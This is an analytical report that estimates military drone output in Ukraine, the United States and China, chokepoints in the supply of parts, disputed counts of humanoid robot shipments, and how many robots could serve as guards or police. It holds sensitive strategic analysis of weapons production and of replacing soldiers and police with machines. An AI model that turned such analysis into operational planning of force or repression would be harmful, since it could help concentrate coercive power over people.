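Travis Metz, who heads the American programme, expects Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output*). The American programme will have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027, which is about 12 days of Ukrainian output. American companies took about five months to deliver 13,440 drones. At Metz's rate, Ukraine made about 2.5 million in that time, nearly 190 times as many.

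The American forces also buy drones outside this programme, and a reliable total is hard to find. According to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, the three leading American makers of small multirotor drones could together produce about 48,000 a year in mid-2025. The Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* cites a 2025 estimate of national capacity of 100,000 a year. Using all of that capacity for the military would have produced about 1.5% as many drones as Ukraine is making in 2026. Capacity has probably grown since, but even if it has tripled, it is still below 5% of Ukraine's output.

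A large total for "unmanned systems" may include few attack drones. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that one of its offices had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were for defence against drones and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

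How fast American output could rise is uncertain. Metz argues that going from zero to 200,000 is harder than growing from there, and he sees no reason why the United States shouldn't eventually rival Ukraine. But the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) cites the Commerce Department's concern that industry might not make drones and parts fast enough in a wartime surge. In response, the president set tariffs that start in September, at 100% on drones over 25 kilograms, drones with thermal cameras and some critical parts, and 25% on lighter drones. A 25% tariff on further parts follows in February 2027. Products from several allied countries face lower tariffs if almost all their critical parts come from the United States or those allies, and companies that build American factories can import some parts duty-free during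 construction.

On the same day, the government made drones easier to export. Most commercial models that fly for less than three hours, up from 30 minutes, no longer need a licence for most destinations, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). Foreign sales could keep factories open in peacetime that the military would need in a war. Tariffs work more slowly, and until new factories open, they make parts more expensive for some of the companies that are short of them. The Pentagon also requires the Ukrainian companies in its competition to form joint ventures and manufacture in the United States if they want future orders, which brings in experience that tariffs can't.

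### China's civilian industry

Tollast cites an estimate that China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts. The figure covers all Chinese makers, so it gives only an upper limit for DJI, the Shenzhen company whose camera drones both armies fly in Ukraine. It doesn't show how many drones China makes.

Estimates of that number are rough. According to United24 Media, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that Ukraine and Russia each made about 4 million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many, which implies a capacity of over 8 million. TechRadar puts the combined output of China and Russia below 20 million. The two estimates are also hard to compare, because the first is for capacity and the second is for output, so they support little more than the view that China could outproduce either Ukraine or Russia.

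Counts of civilian drones would leave out any that the Chinese military orders separately and any that other countries assemble from Chinese parts, including many of Ukraine's. But a count that included toys would overstate how many drones could carry a useful load. Tollast repeats a report that China ordered a million small drones for delivery by 2026, the only large military order in the published record. If Driscoll is right about capacity, that order would have taken up at most about an eighth of one year's production.

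Farm drones may matter more than camera drones, because they already lift heavy loads and work in bad weather. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide. Tollast doesn't simply accept the claim, but cites a separate estimate of 251,000 in China alone. Ukraine based its night bombers closely on farm drones, and both armies use motors that a Shenzhen company makes for them. A farm drone factory could therefore switch to bombers with few changes to the airframe. The software might take more work. According to one account, Ukrainian users modified DJI's software 40 times in two years, partly to remove limits DJI had set for civilian customers.

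China also supplies both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops flew thousands of DJI drones in the defence of Kyiv in 2022, despite a stated ban on exporting them to the war. Russian companies advertise home-assembled drones whose motors carry Chinese brand names. Russia and Ukraine compete for the same goods, and Ukrainian buyers have described losing fibre-optic cable to Russian bidders after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer.

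This gives Beijing a way to slow either army. In December 2024 China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that China has restricted exports of batteries, motors and flight controllers to the United States, Europe and Ukraine. A ruler who replaced soldiers with imported machines would depend less on his own people and more on a foreign supplier. A supply cut-off would affect a force of FPV drones within weeks, while robots that last for years would keep working until they needed spare parts.

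### The parts that limit production

American law already bars some Chinese companies and components from military drones. The Drone Dominance Program adds stricter rules in stages. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* lists these rules for each part. The excluded countries are mainly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

| Part | Minimum from August 2026 | Added from February 2027 |
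|---|---|---|
| Motors | assembly outside the excluded countries | magnets and windings from outside them; makers disclose the source of the rare earths |
| Batteries | pack assembly outside them, with nothing from the Chinese maker CATL | cells from outside them |
| Flight controllers | assembly outside them | circuit boards from outside them |

**Motors** are the hardest of these to replace because of the magnets inside. A small drone motor uses 5 to 15 grams of neodymium-iron-boron magnet, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. SOFX cites industry estimates as high as 98%. Metz thinks the vast majority of the drones in an earlier round contained Chinese motors. One specialist told Tollast that non-Chinese magnets would cost ten times as much. A hobbyist can build the rest of the motor by hand, but Allan Evans, who runs the American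 parts company Unusual Machines, says the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors at an acceptable price.

Drones need little magnet material. A drone with four motors uses 20 to 60 grams, so a million need 20 to 60 tonnes. A single wind turbine can use several hundred kilograms, enough for thousands of drones. In an emergency, a government could therefore put drones ahead of cars and turbines, if it had magnets to ration. American factories, however, were on course to meet only about 10% of the country's demand for magnets in 2025. SOFX reports that a ban on Chinese magnet materials in American military equipment is due in January 2027 and that defence companies want a delay. Humanoids draw on the same supply of magnets, for the electric motors in their joints.

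**Batteries** depend on China at an earlier stage, when the raw materials are refined. CSIS estimates that China refines about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for battery anodes, and Beijing has restricted graphite exports since 2023. Drones, electric cars and humanoids all use lithium-ion cells, so their manufacturers compete for the same materials. Carmakers buy far more than drone or humanoid companies do, which makes supply tight for a small drone company. But a country with a large car industry also has a lot of battery production it could divert to drones and humanoids.

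**Flight controllers** are small circuit boards that turn a pilot's commands into motor speeds. The Chinese company SpeedyBee dominated the Ukrainian market until Ukraine began assembling its own, often with similar chips. Tollast found SpeedyBee's controller and motor-speed unit on sale together for $70, while a pair that met American rules cost more than $180. Many controllers use processors from the European company STMicroelectronics, which has expanded production in China to keep costs down. Buyers can't always tell where a chip comes from. In a 2024 survey of 200 companies, 44% could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants, and American inspectors who take drones apart have found counterfeit chips and others with their markings wiped. Humanoids need more powerful computers, but they can compete with drones for the simpler chips that control motors and for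 memory, which one American drone maker lists among its scarcest parts.

**Cameras** are easier to replace. Japan's Sony supplies cameras for drones that meet American rules and is moving most of its camera production from China to Thailand. Thermal cameras, which detect people and vehicles in the dark, are harder to replace because their best lenses use germanium. China dominates the germanium supply and restricts exports, and one North American manufacturer has had serious trouble getting any. Ukraine makes its own thermal camera for FPV drones, but its resolution is low. Humanoids mostly need ordinary cameras, so their makers compete for supply more with phone and car makers than with military drone makers.

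**Explosives** are a separate limit on attack drones, but surveillance drones and humanoids built for police work don't need them. The Pentagon has picked five possible warhead suppliers, including Northrop Grumman and several small firms, all of which need arms-export licences to sell warheads abroad. The plan for the second Gauntlet required only 40% of the drones to arrive with live munitions. If the same share holds for the full order of 60,000 drones, about 24,000 would be ready to use as weapons.

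**Actuators, gears and screws** matter for humanoids but hardly at all for small drones, whose propellers usually sit directly on the motor. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. In most humanoids it combines an electric motor with either a gear, which trades speed for turning force, or a screw, which turns rotation into a straight push. Japanese companies have long led in precision gears, and European ones in the roller screws that some humanoids use in their legs. Chinese makers are expanding in both. A robot with 30 powered joints needs 30 actuators, so a million robots would need 30 million, while a million quadcopters would need 4 million motors. Humanoid makers compete for gears and screws mainly with makers of factory robots and machine tools. The Drone Dominance rules do not cover these parts, but Chinese limits on magnets affect the motor inside each actuator.

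Public money for parts could help both the drone and robot industries. A Pentagon lending office has offered $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make motors, power controls, vision systems and other parts for drones and robots. The operator of such a plant could decide quite late which of the two to supply.

### Part shipments as an early warning

A factory needs motors before it can ship a drone, so purchases of parts can rise weeks or months before output does. Parts shortages also give early warning of changes in output. Before the first orders were placed, West told the Senate that they might strain parts makers, and the deliveries came late. Parts that cross a border also leave customs records, even if a government keeps visitors out of the assembly hall.

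Shipments of parts are hard to use for counting drones because most parts have other uses. Small electric motors go into toys, model aircraft and household appliances, and interceptor drones often use the same motors as attack drones. Imports may also rise because buyers are stockpiling, as European carmakers have done with magnets, or fall because the goods now travel through a third country. Magnet shipments are the least useful for counting drones, because the magnets in a million drones weigh no more than those in a few hundred wind turbines.

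Comparing imports of several parts helps in estimating how many drones a country built. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country imports enough motors for 2 million drones in a year, but enough flight controllers for only 600,000 and enough video transmitters for 700,000. If it makes none of these parts at home and started with no stocks, it can't have built more than 600,000 drones, and the remaining motors went into other products or into storage. Flight controllers and video transmitters are better evidence of drone output than motors because fewer other products use them.

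CSIS notes that even the Pentagon can't see much of its own supply chain beyond its main contractors. An executive order of July 2026 is meant to change this by making contractors trace every component back to its raw materials, according to DroneLife (2026). Outsiders won't have such records for China, and customs data are little help because Chinese factories can buy almost everything at home. Tracing parts therefore works worst for China, which has the most capacity.

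Orders for compact gears and roller screws should be a better sign of humanoid production than orders for motors. Factory robots and machine tools use these parts too, but not usually in matched sets for arms and legs. An order for a million such sets would be hard to explain unless they were for humanoids, though it wouldn't show whether the robots were going to warehouses or to the police.

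## Counting humanoid robots

Outsiders seldom see a factory's orders for parts such as gears and screws, so figures for humanoid robots come from market research firms, Chinese industry bodies and the makers themselves. At least five organisations counted the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and the highest count is more than twice the lowest.

Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 humanoid robots worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Two Chinese industry bodies gave higher numbers for China alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), and a group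 called the Committee of 100 gave a figure of more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | about 19,100 | world |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | world |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | world |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
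| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | China |

SAG and IDC both credit Chinese makers with at least 95% of world shipments, so the gap comes mainly from how each organisation counts Chinese robots.

### What each organisation counts

Some counts of humanoid robots include only those with legs. Unitree Robotics, of Hangzhou, leaves wheeled and dual-arm robots out of its total, according to Shen in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Its Shanghai rival AgiBot includes them. AgiBot's first 5,000 robots were 1,742 full-size A-series machines, 1,846 half-size X-series machines and 1,412 G-series machines, which have arms and a torso on a wheeled base. Only 3,588 of them would count under Unitree's rule. In 2025 AgiBot shipped 5,168 robots, including wheeled ones, while Unitree shipped more than 5,500. The research firm Omdia ranked AgiBot first because it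 had estimated Unitree's shipments at only about 4,200.

Whether the research firms count wheeled robots explains less of the gap between their totals. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) treats wheeled humanoids as a separate category, and Counterpoint's count includes AgiBot's wheeled G series and the robots of Galbot, a Beijing company that makes wheeled machines. SAG's figure for AgiBot, 8,400 robots, is probably too high to exclude the whole G series.

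Small robots from lesser-known makers probably matter more. Without AgiBot and Unitree, SAG's total falls to about 4,800, Counterpoint's to 5,300 and IDC's to 11,400. (*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the two leaders as about 8,600 and 5,000.) So IDC's total is higher entirely because it counts more robots from other makers. The growth rates imply that IDC's total was the lowest of the three a year earlier, at about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, compared with 5,100 for SAG and roughly 5,500 for Counterpoint. IDC was therefore probably counting something in 2026 that hardly existed in early 2025. It may have been the small, cheap humanoids that, according to IDC's commentary, Chinese companies have begun to sell online to families.

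An organisation can also count a robot when it is finished, when it leaves the factory, or when the customer accepts it. Unitree gave all three figures in the prospectus for its share listing. According to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold. In January it had announced output of more than 6,500. Unitree may have kept the extra 800 or so for testing, but this is a guess. The counts for one company in one year thus range from 5,215 to more than 6,500, a spread of about 25%.

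The gap between robots built and robots shipped seems to have widened in 2026. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged robots by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), including 6,000 to 7,000 made before 2026. It therefore made at least 11,000 in a little over seven months, or roughly 9,000 by the end of June at a steady pace. The research firms put its shipments at only 5,000 to 7,000. If IDC had counted Unitree's output instead of its shipments, its total for Chinese makers would be about 28,000, close to the alliance's 30,000. The alliance may have counted robots made, though the match could be a coincidence.

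Sales figures miss robots that their makers keep. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only external sales and leaves out prototypes, trials and internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). If a company put a hundred robots it had made to work in its own plant, a count of installations would include them but Morgan Stanley's forecast would not. Sales figures can also miss rented robots. Counterpoint notes that China's entertainment rental market uses AgiBot's small X2 widely. A sales count may include one of these robots when a rental firm buys it, but not if the maker keeps it and rents it out by the day.

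None of this explains the figure of 40,000. 廖 notes that the Committee of 100 did not disclose how it counted, and neither did an earlier report that put Chinese shipments at 14,400 in 2025. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so if each of the smaller ones added only about 75 robots, the total would rise by 10,000, and the research firms could well have missed them. But the figure could just as easily include orders, toys or robots in storage.

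The alliance's numbers also look high for individual companies. The alliance credited Leju Robotics with more than 2,000 robots in 2025. Omdia put Leju's share at 4% of a world total of 13,000, or about 500 robots, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and Counterpoint found that Leju shipped 650 in the first half of 2026. Until the two Chinese bodies publish their definitions, 19,000 to 25,000 is the better range for robots that reached a customer.

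### From 13,000 a year to 16,000 a quarter

The series usually starts with Omdia's count of 13,000 humanoid robots. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

Comparing Omdia's 2025 figure with Counterpoint's 2026 figure exaggerates the growth. Counterpoint's own figure for 2025 was 16,000 robots (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC's was over 18,000. Counterpoint's figure for nine months of 2026 is 2.4 times its figure for all of 2025, but 2.9 times Omdia's. Omdia's 13,000 also included a low estimate for Unitree, which Omdia had raised to more than 5,000 by June, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026).

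Even the higher totals are small compared with drone production. At the rate the Pentagon's Travis Metz expects for 2026, Ukraine would make 38,000 FPV drones in under three days.

### The main Chinese makers

Four companies account for most of the robots. The table's 2025 figures come from Omdia for AgiBot and from company filings for Unitree and UBTECH, a listed company in Shenzhen. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Counterpoint. The third-quarter figures are Counterpoint's total of 16,000 multiplied by the market shares in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

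| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Main types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 4,600 | full-size, half-size and wheeled |
| Unitree | 5,511 | over 7,000 | 4,200 | mostly medium and compact, with legs |
| UBTECH | 1,079 | about 1,000 | 3,200 | full-size industrial, plus newer models for greeting visitors |
| Galbot | no separate figure | over 1,100 | 800 | wheeled, with two arms |

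AgiBot's numbers are the hardest to check. In September it told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that it had shipped more than 8,600 robots in the first half of the year (*机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*, 2026). A month later it gave the figure as 9,700 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The first number matches IDC's count, and the second is Counterpoint's.

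AgiBot's production milestones don't settle whether it shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026, as Counterpoint reports. The company finished its 5,000th robot on 8 December 2025 and announced its 15,000th in late June 2026. If the second milestone also counts robots made, AgiBot made about 9,000 in the first half of 2026 and could have shipped 9,700 only by using up its existing stock. But *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes the 15,000 as deliveries. Subtracting the 5,168 delivered in 2025 leaves at most about 9,800, which fits Counterpoint's figure.

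AgiBot's robots range from the full-size A series down to the X2, which weighs 33.8 kilograms and has 28 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), according to Pandaily's *AgiBot's 5,000th Humanoid Robot — the Lingxi X2 — Rolls Off the Line* (2025). The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, or at most about 206,000 yuan ($30,000) for each of 9,700 robots.

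Unitree sells the full-size H1, the medium-sized G1, the compact R1 and a second full-size model, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The G1 makes up most of its shipments. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, so the company had sold only about 400 before 2025. Its humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan ($25,000) in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

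Unitree's revenue, about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, provides a check on estimates of its shipments. If humanoids brought in half of that, as they did in 2025, Counterpoint's count of 7,000 robots implies an average price of 82,000 yuan, about half the 2025 price. IDC's count of 5,000 implies an average of 115,000 yuan. Either Counterpoint's count is too high or Unitree's buyers have moved sharply towards its cheapest robots.

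UBTECH sells fewer, larger and much more expensive machines. In 2025 it sold 1,079 full-size robots for about 820 million yuan including related services, or roughly 760,000 yuan ($112,000) each. Omdia's estimate, reported by TechNode, was 1,000. By the end of that year UBTECH could make more than 6,000 robots a year, over five times its sales, so a count based on capacity would have been far too high. Its jump in the third quarter of 2026 came largely from a new series of lifelike robots for interacting with visitors, so it is weak evidence of demand from factories.

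Galbot's S1, launched in January 2026, is a wheeled robot with two arms for handling heavy loads in factories and warehouses. The company also works with the delivery firm Meituan to supply robots to pharmacies, a project that has moved from a trial to regular operation.

Smaller makers' prices vary widely. EngineAI, in Shenzhen, charges 180,000 yuan ($26,600) for a basic full-size robot, and Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for a machine 1.7 metres tall. Chan also found Chinese humanoids for under $6,000. An extra thousand robots could therefore be cheap companions for children or adult-sized machines.

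### The American programmes

American companies have shipped far fewer robots. Omdia estimates that companies in a group including Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped 150 to 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Omdia's market shares suggest totals near the bottom of that range. Tesla and Agility each had 1%, which after rounding means fewer than 200 robots, and Figure had 2%, or perhaps 200 to 300.

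Counterpoint attributed nearly 5% of the robots installed in 2025, or about 800, to Tesla. The most likely explanation is that Tesla uses them itself. It builds its Optimus robot partly for its own factories, and Counterpoint's figure may include machines that never went to a customer. If so, Tesla had more robots than it had shipped, but they were prototypes used by the engineers who were still developing them.

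Omdia's ranking doesn't list 1X, which makes the household robot Neo, or Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas. Any robots they shipped in 2025 fall within the 10% that Omdia assigns to "others", along with those of many small Chinese firms.

All of these programmes together account for at most a small share of shipments in the first half of 2026. SAG's figures put the share of makers outside China at less than 3%, or under 600 robots. IDC's put it at about 5%, or some 1,250 robots, which AgiBot ships in less than a month. Industry analysts note that American companies have put technical sophistication ahead of volume, so shipment counts may understate their progress.

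The number of robots in a country also depends on imports. According to IDC, Chinese companies made about 95% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. At least 4,000 Chinese robots therefore went abroad, more than three times the output of all other countries combined. The United States has since restricted imports. New foreign-made models generally can't get the radio approval they need for sale there, although models that already had it remain legal.

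### What the robots do

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of AI training data, which people record by guiding robots through tasks. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. IDC similarly puts 69% in research and education, performances and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8% in 2025. SAG, however, puts more than 70% in "industrial and commercial applications".

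Most of this conflict probably comes from the word "commercial", because SAG seems to sort robots by who pays for them and Counterpoint by what they do. Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 37%. To reach 70%, SAG would have to include about half of the robots that Counterpoint assigns to entertainment, research and data. Businesses do buy many of those robots, for example to hire them out as dancers or to record data for their AI models.

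SAG's remarks about individual makers support this reading. It puts Unitree at 31% of the market and describes research, education and performance as a meaningful part of the company's business. If most of Unitree's robots fall outside "industrial and commercial", nearly all other makers' robots must fall inside it. But in December 2025 AgiBot's founder, Peng Zhihui, described performances and guided tours as his robots' most widespread uses, according to Qiao in *AgiBot's 5,000th Robot Rolls Off Production Line*. SAG is therefore probably counting many robots that perform or guide tours as commercial.

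Based on Counterpoint's shares for each use, only about 4,000 robots went into manufacturing and logistics in those six months, and many of those were being tested. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint described industrial and warehouse use as still mostly experimental in the third quarter. In June, AgiBot's G2 robots spent six days inspecting tablet computers on a commercial production line while the company streamed the work live. The test went well, but the decision to broadcast it suggests that such work was not yet routine.

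Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. This matters more for policing than the factory trials, because a robot that guides visitors has to cope with strangers who crowd it, block its way and ask unexpected questions. A robot on a production line meets few people, and most of them know how to behave around it.

### How many could stand guard

The simplest police job for a humanoid is guarding a fixed post, such as a gate or a lobby. Over an eight-hour shift, the guard watches, asks visitors their business, calls for help and blocks the way. Yicai reports that AgiBot offers its robots for security patrols, among other uses, and EngineAI suggests its full-size robots as guards. These are sales pitches, and the published shipment figures don't include the number of robots in such jobs.

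A robot guard must be big and heavy enough that people can't simply move it aside. That rules out the X2, which weighs about as much as a ten-year-old child, and probably Unitree's G1, which Counterpoint also classes as small. No maker publishes its 2026 shipments by size, so the following estimate assumes a mix of sizes for each company.

| Maker | Shipped, January to September 2026 | Large enough | Assumed share |
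|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 14,300 | 5,700 to 9,000 | 40% to 63% |
| Unitree | 11,200 | 600 to 1,100 | 5% to 10% |
| UBTECH | 4,100 | 2,000 to 4,100 | half to all |
| Galbot | 1,900 | 1,900 | all |
| Others | 6,500 | 1,600 to 3,200 | a quarter to a half |
| Total | 38,000 | 11,800 to 19,300 | 31% to 51% |

AgiBot's upper figure assumes the same mix as in its first 5,000 robots, of which 63% were full-size or wheeled. The lower figure allows for the X2's popularity since then. The range for "others" is little more than a guess.

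Running time would rule out fewer robots than size does. More than 300 AgiBot robots have worked eight hours a day at a theme park in Zhuhai since late September, and X2 robots in shops work more than ten, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026). The article is favourable to AgiBot and doesn't mention how often staff changed a battery or had to help a robot. The park's 300 robots cover a little over a hundred spots, so some may be filling in while others charge. But a guard mostly stands in place, and a wheeled base needs almost no power to stay upright. With a charger or spare batteries nearby, most of the large machines could probably last a shift.

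Many more humanoids can't be counted because they need human help. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chan that humanoids remain fragile and depend on highly structured surroundings. In Beijing, one cleaning service sends a human cleaner along with its robot. At the city's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC, even though the teams knew the course in advance and nobody was trying to stop the robots.

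The robots most likely to guard a post with little help are large ones that already work among the public every day. A low estimate of about 1,100 includes half of Galbot's 1,900 robots and 100 to 200 of AgiBot's in parks and shops. A high estimate of about 4,100 includes all of Galbot's robots, 500 of AgiBot's and a tenth of the other large machines. So between 3% and 11% of the humanoids shipped in those nine months could plausibly stand guard now, if guarding means watching and reporting. Far fewer could stop an adult from walking past, because their current jobs, such as dispensing medicine and greeting visitors, don't prepare them to restrain people.

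Better software could raise that share without any new robots, since perhaps 12,000 to 19,000 of the machines are already large enough. It would do much less for the rest, half or more of the total, which are too small to block a doorway however well they move.

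## From machines made to machines in service

A shipment count includes each machine once, on the day it leaves the maker. The number that a ruler can use on a given day depends just as much on how long each one lasts. From one year to the next,

*next year's fleet = this year's fleet − losses + output*

If output stays the same, the fleet levels off, as the police robots did in the earlier example, at

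*steady fleet = yearly output × service life in years*

If an army receives 8.5 million FPV drones a year, the middle of Firsov's estimate for Ukraine, and uses up each one 30 days after delivery, it has 8.5 million × 30/365, or about 700,000, on hand. If a country makes 60,000 robots a year and each lasts four years, its fleet levels off at 240,000. The robot fleet is about a third as large as the drone stock, even though factories make only about one robot for every 140 drones.

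The drone fleet reaches its full size in a month, but the robot fleet takes four years. A young robot industry therefore always has far fewer machines in service than its production rate would eventually sustain. In the third quarter of 2026, humanoid makers worldwide shipped robots at a rate of about 64,000 a year, slightly above the rate in the example. But Counterpoint's counts for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to only 54,000 robots, and some of those have surely broken down.

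### How fast Ukraine uses up its drones

The 30 days in the first example are an assumption, but Ukraine's published combat results give some idea of the real rate of use. From January to mid-November 2026, the defence ministry counted over 2 million targets hit by drones, including more than 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded (Укрінформ, *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей*, 2026). At 8.5 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 7.5 million FPV drones in that time, or nearly four for each hit and over 20 for each casualty. At the ministry's planned output of 7 million a year, the ratios would be about three and 19.

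These hits are better documented than most wartime claims. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how troops upload video of each strike to DELTA, the army's battlefield-management system, where specialists from Brave1, a government-backed technology programme, check it. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on new equipment, so they have good reason to film every success and some reason to submit doubtful hits. *Сили оборони з початку року уразили понад 2 млн ворожих цілей* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) adds that keeping a single record for each hit prevents double counting. A verified hit shows only that the drone struck its target, which may have survived.

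The monthly figures also show that more hits did not bring more casualties. The casualty figures below come from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026).

| Month of 2026 | Targets hit | Soldiers killed or wounded | Hits per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 3.6 |
| March | 157,200 | 33,989 | 4.6 |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 | 5.9 |
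| July | 226,370 | 30,272 | 7.5 |
| September | 255,930 | 32,739 | 7.8 |

Many of the targets were other drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) counts 408,000 by 22 October, which would be more than a fifth of all hits up to then. Interceptors, which Firsov left out of his estimate, probably made most of these hits, though mobile fire groups and army aviation also helped bring down the Shahed types, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). Subtracting some 450,000 such hits by mid-November leaves about 1.55 million, or nearly five FPV drones per hit. Bombers and long-range drones made some of the remaining hits, so the true number of FPV drones per hit is higher.

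But not every drone made was flown. *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць* (Чиренко, 2026) reports 449,000 combat missions and 226,000 targets hit in July. That is about two missions per hit, roughly half the number of drones made per hit.

The gap is puzzlingly large. РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports that by 1 October, units had logged over 3 million strike missions in Mission Control, the part of DELTA that records flights. Ukraine would have made about 6.4 million FPV drones by then. If all the drones not used in those missions had gone into storage, the army would have stored more than 3 million in nine months, nearly five times the 700,000 in the worked example.

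It's more likely that many flights went unrecorded. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, described Mission Control as new in February. Units logged about 196,000 missions of all kinds a month at the start of the year and 1.8 million in September. Hits rose far more slowly, which suggests that units were still adopting the app. Some drones also break before take-off or go to training schools, and sometimes two are sent to one target. Firsov's estimate may also be too high. A ruler planning a force from factory figures would face the same uncertainty, since even an army that films its strikes can't easily account for half of its drones.

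### Stockpiles of long-range drones

Long-range drones can stay in storage much longer, because an army can save them for a large raid. At the end of September 2026, Russia had about 10,000 piston-engine strike drones in reserve and was making about 2,000 jet-powered ones a month, according to unnamed Ukrainian military sources cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. Russia had launched 4,335 strike drones in April, and at that pace the reserve alone would last about ten weeks.

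The stock formula can be used to check the figures for jet drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shahed-238 drones among those intercepted, a category that presumably includes the newer Russian models. Air defences had just reached a record interception rate of 84% against jet drones, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). If they did no better in October, Russia launched at least 3,200. If it produced 2,000 that month, about 1,200 must have come from storage, which fits the analysts' view in September that Russia was holding jet drones back. Alternatively, output had already risen well above 2,000.

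### Ground robots

Ground robots usually make several trips before a drone or a mine stops them. They completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and the vast majority were supply runs (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts August's total above 25,000. Farrell notes that units log successful missions to earn points, so the totals probably leave out many failed runs.

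*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. The brigade's robots carried 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Soldiers would otherwise have carried much of that load, often on foot. Ground robot missions are therefore a better measure than drone hits of how much human work machines have taken over, though that work is mostly moving supplies and evacuating the wounded. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that attack.

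Ukraine's losses of ground robots are heavy. Bidochko recounts that the army lost six robots trying to fetch a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, before a seventh brought him out on a 64-kilometre trip. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes another rescue that took four. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a robot commander in the Khartiia brigade says that robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk.

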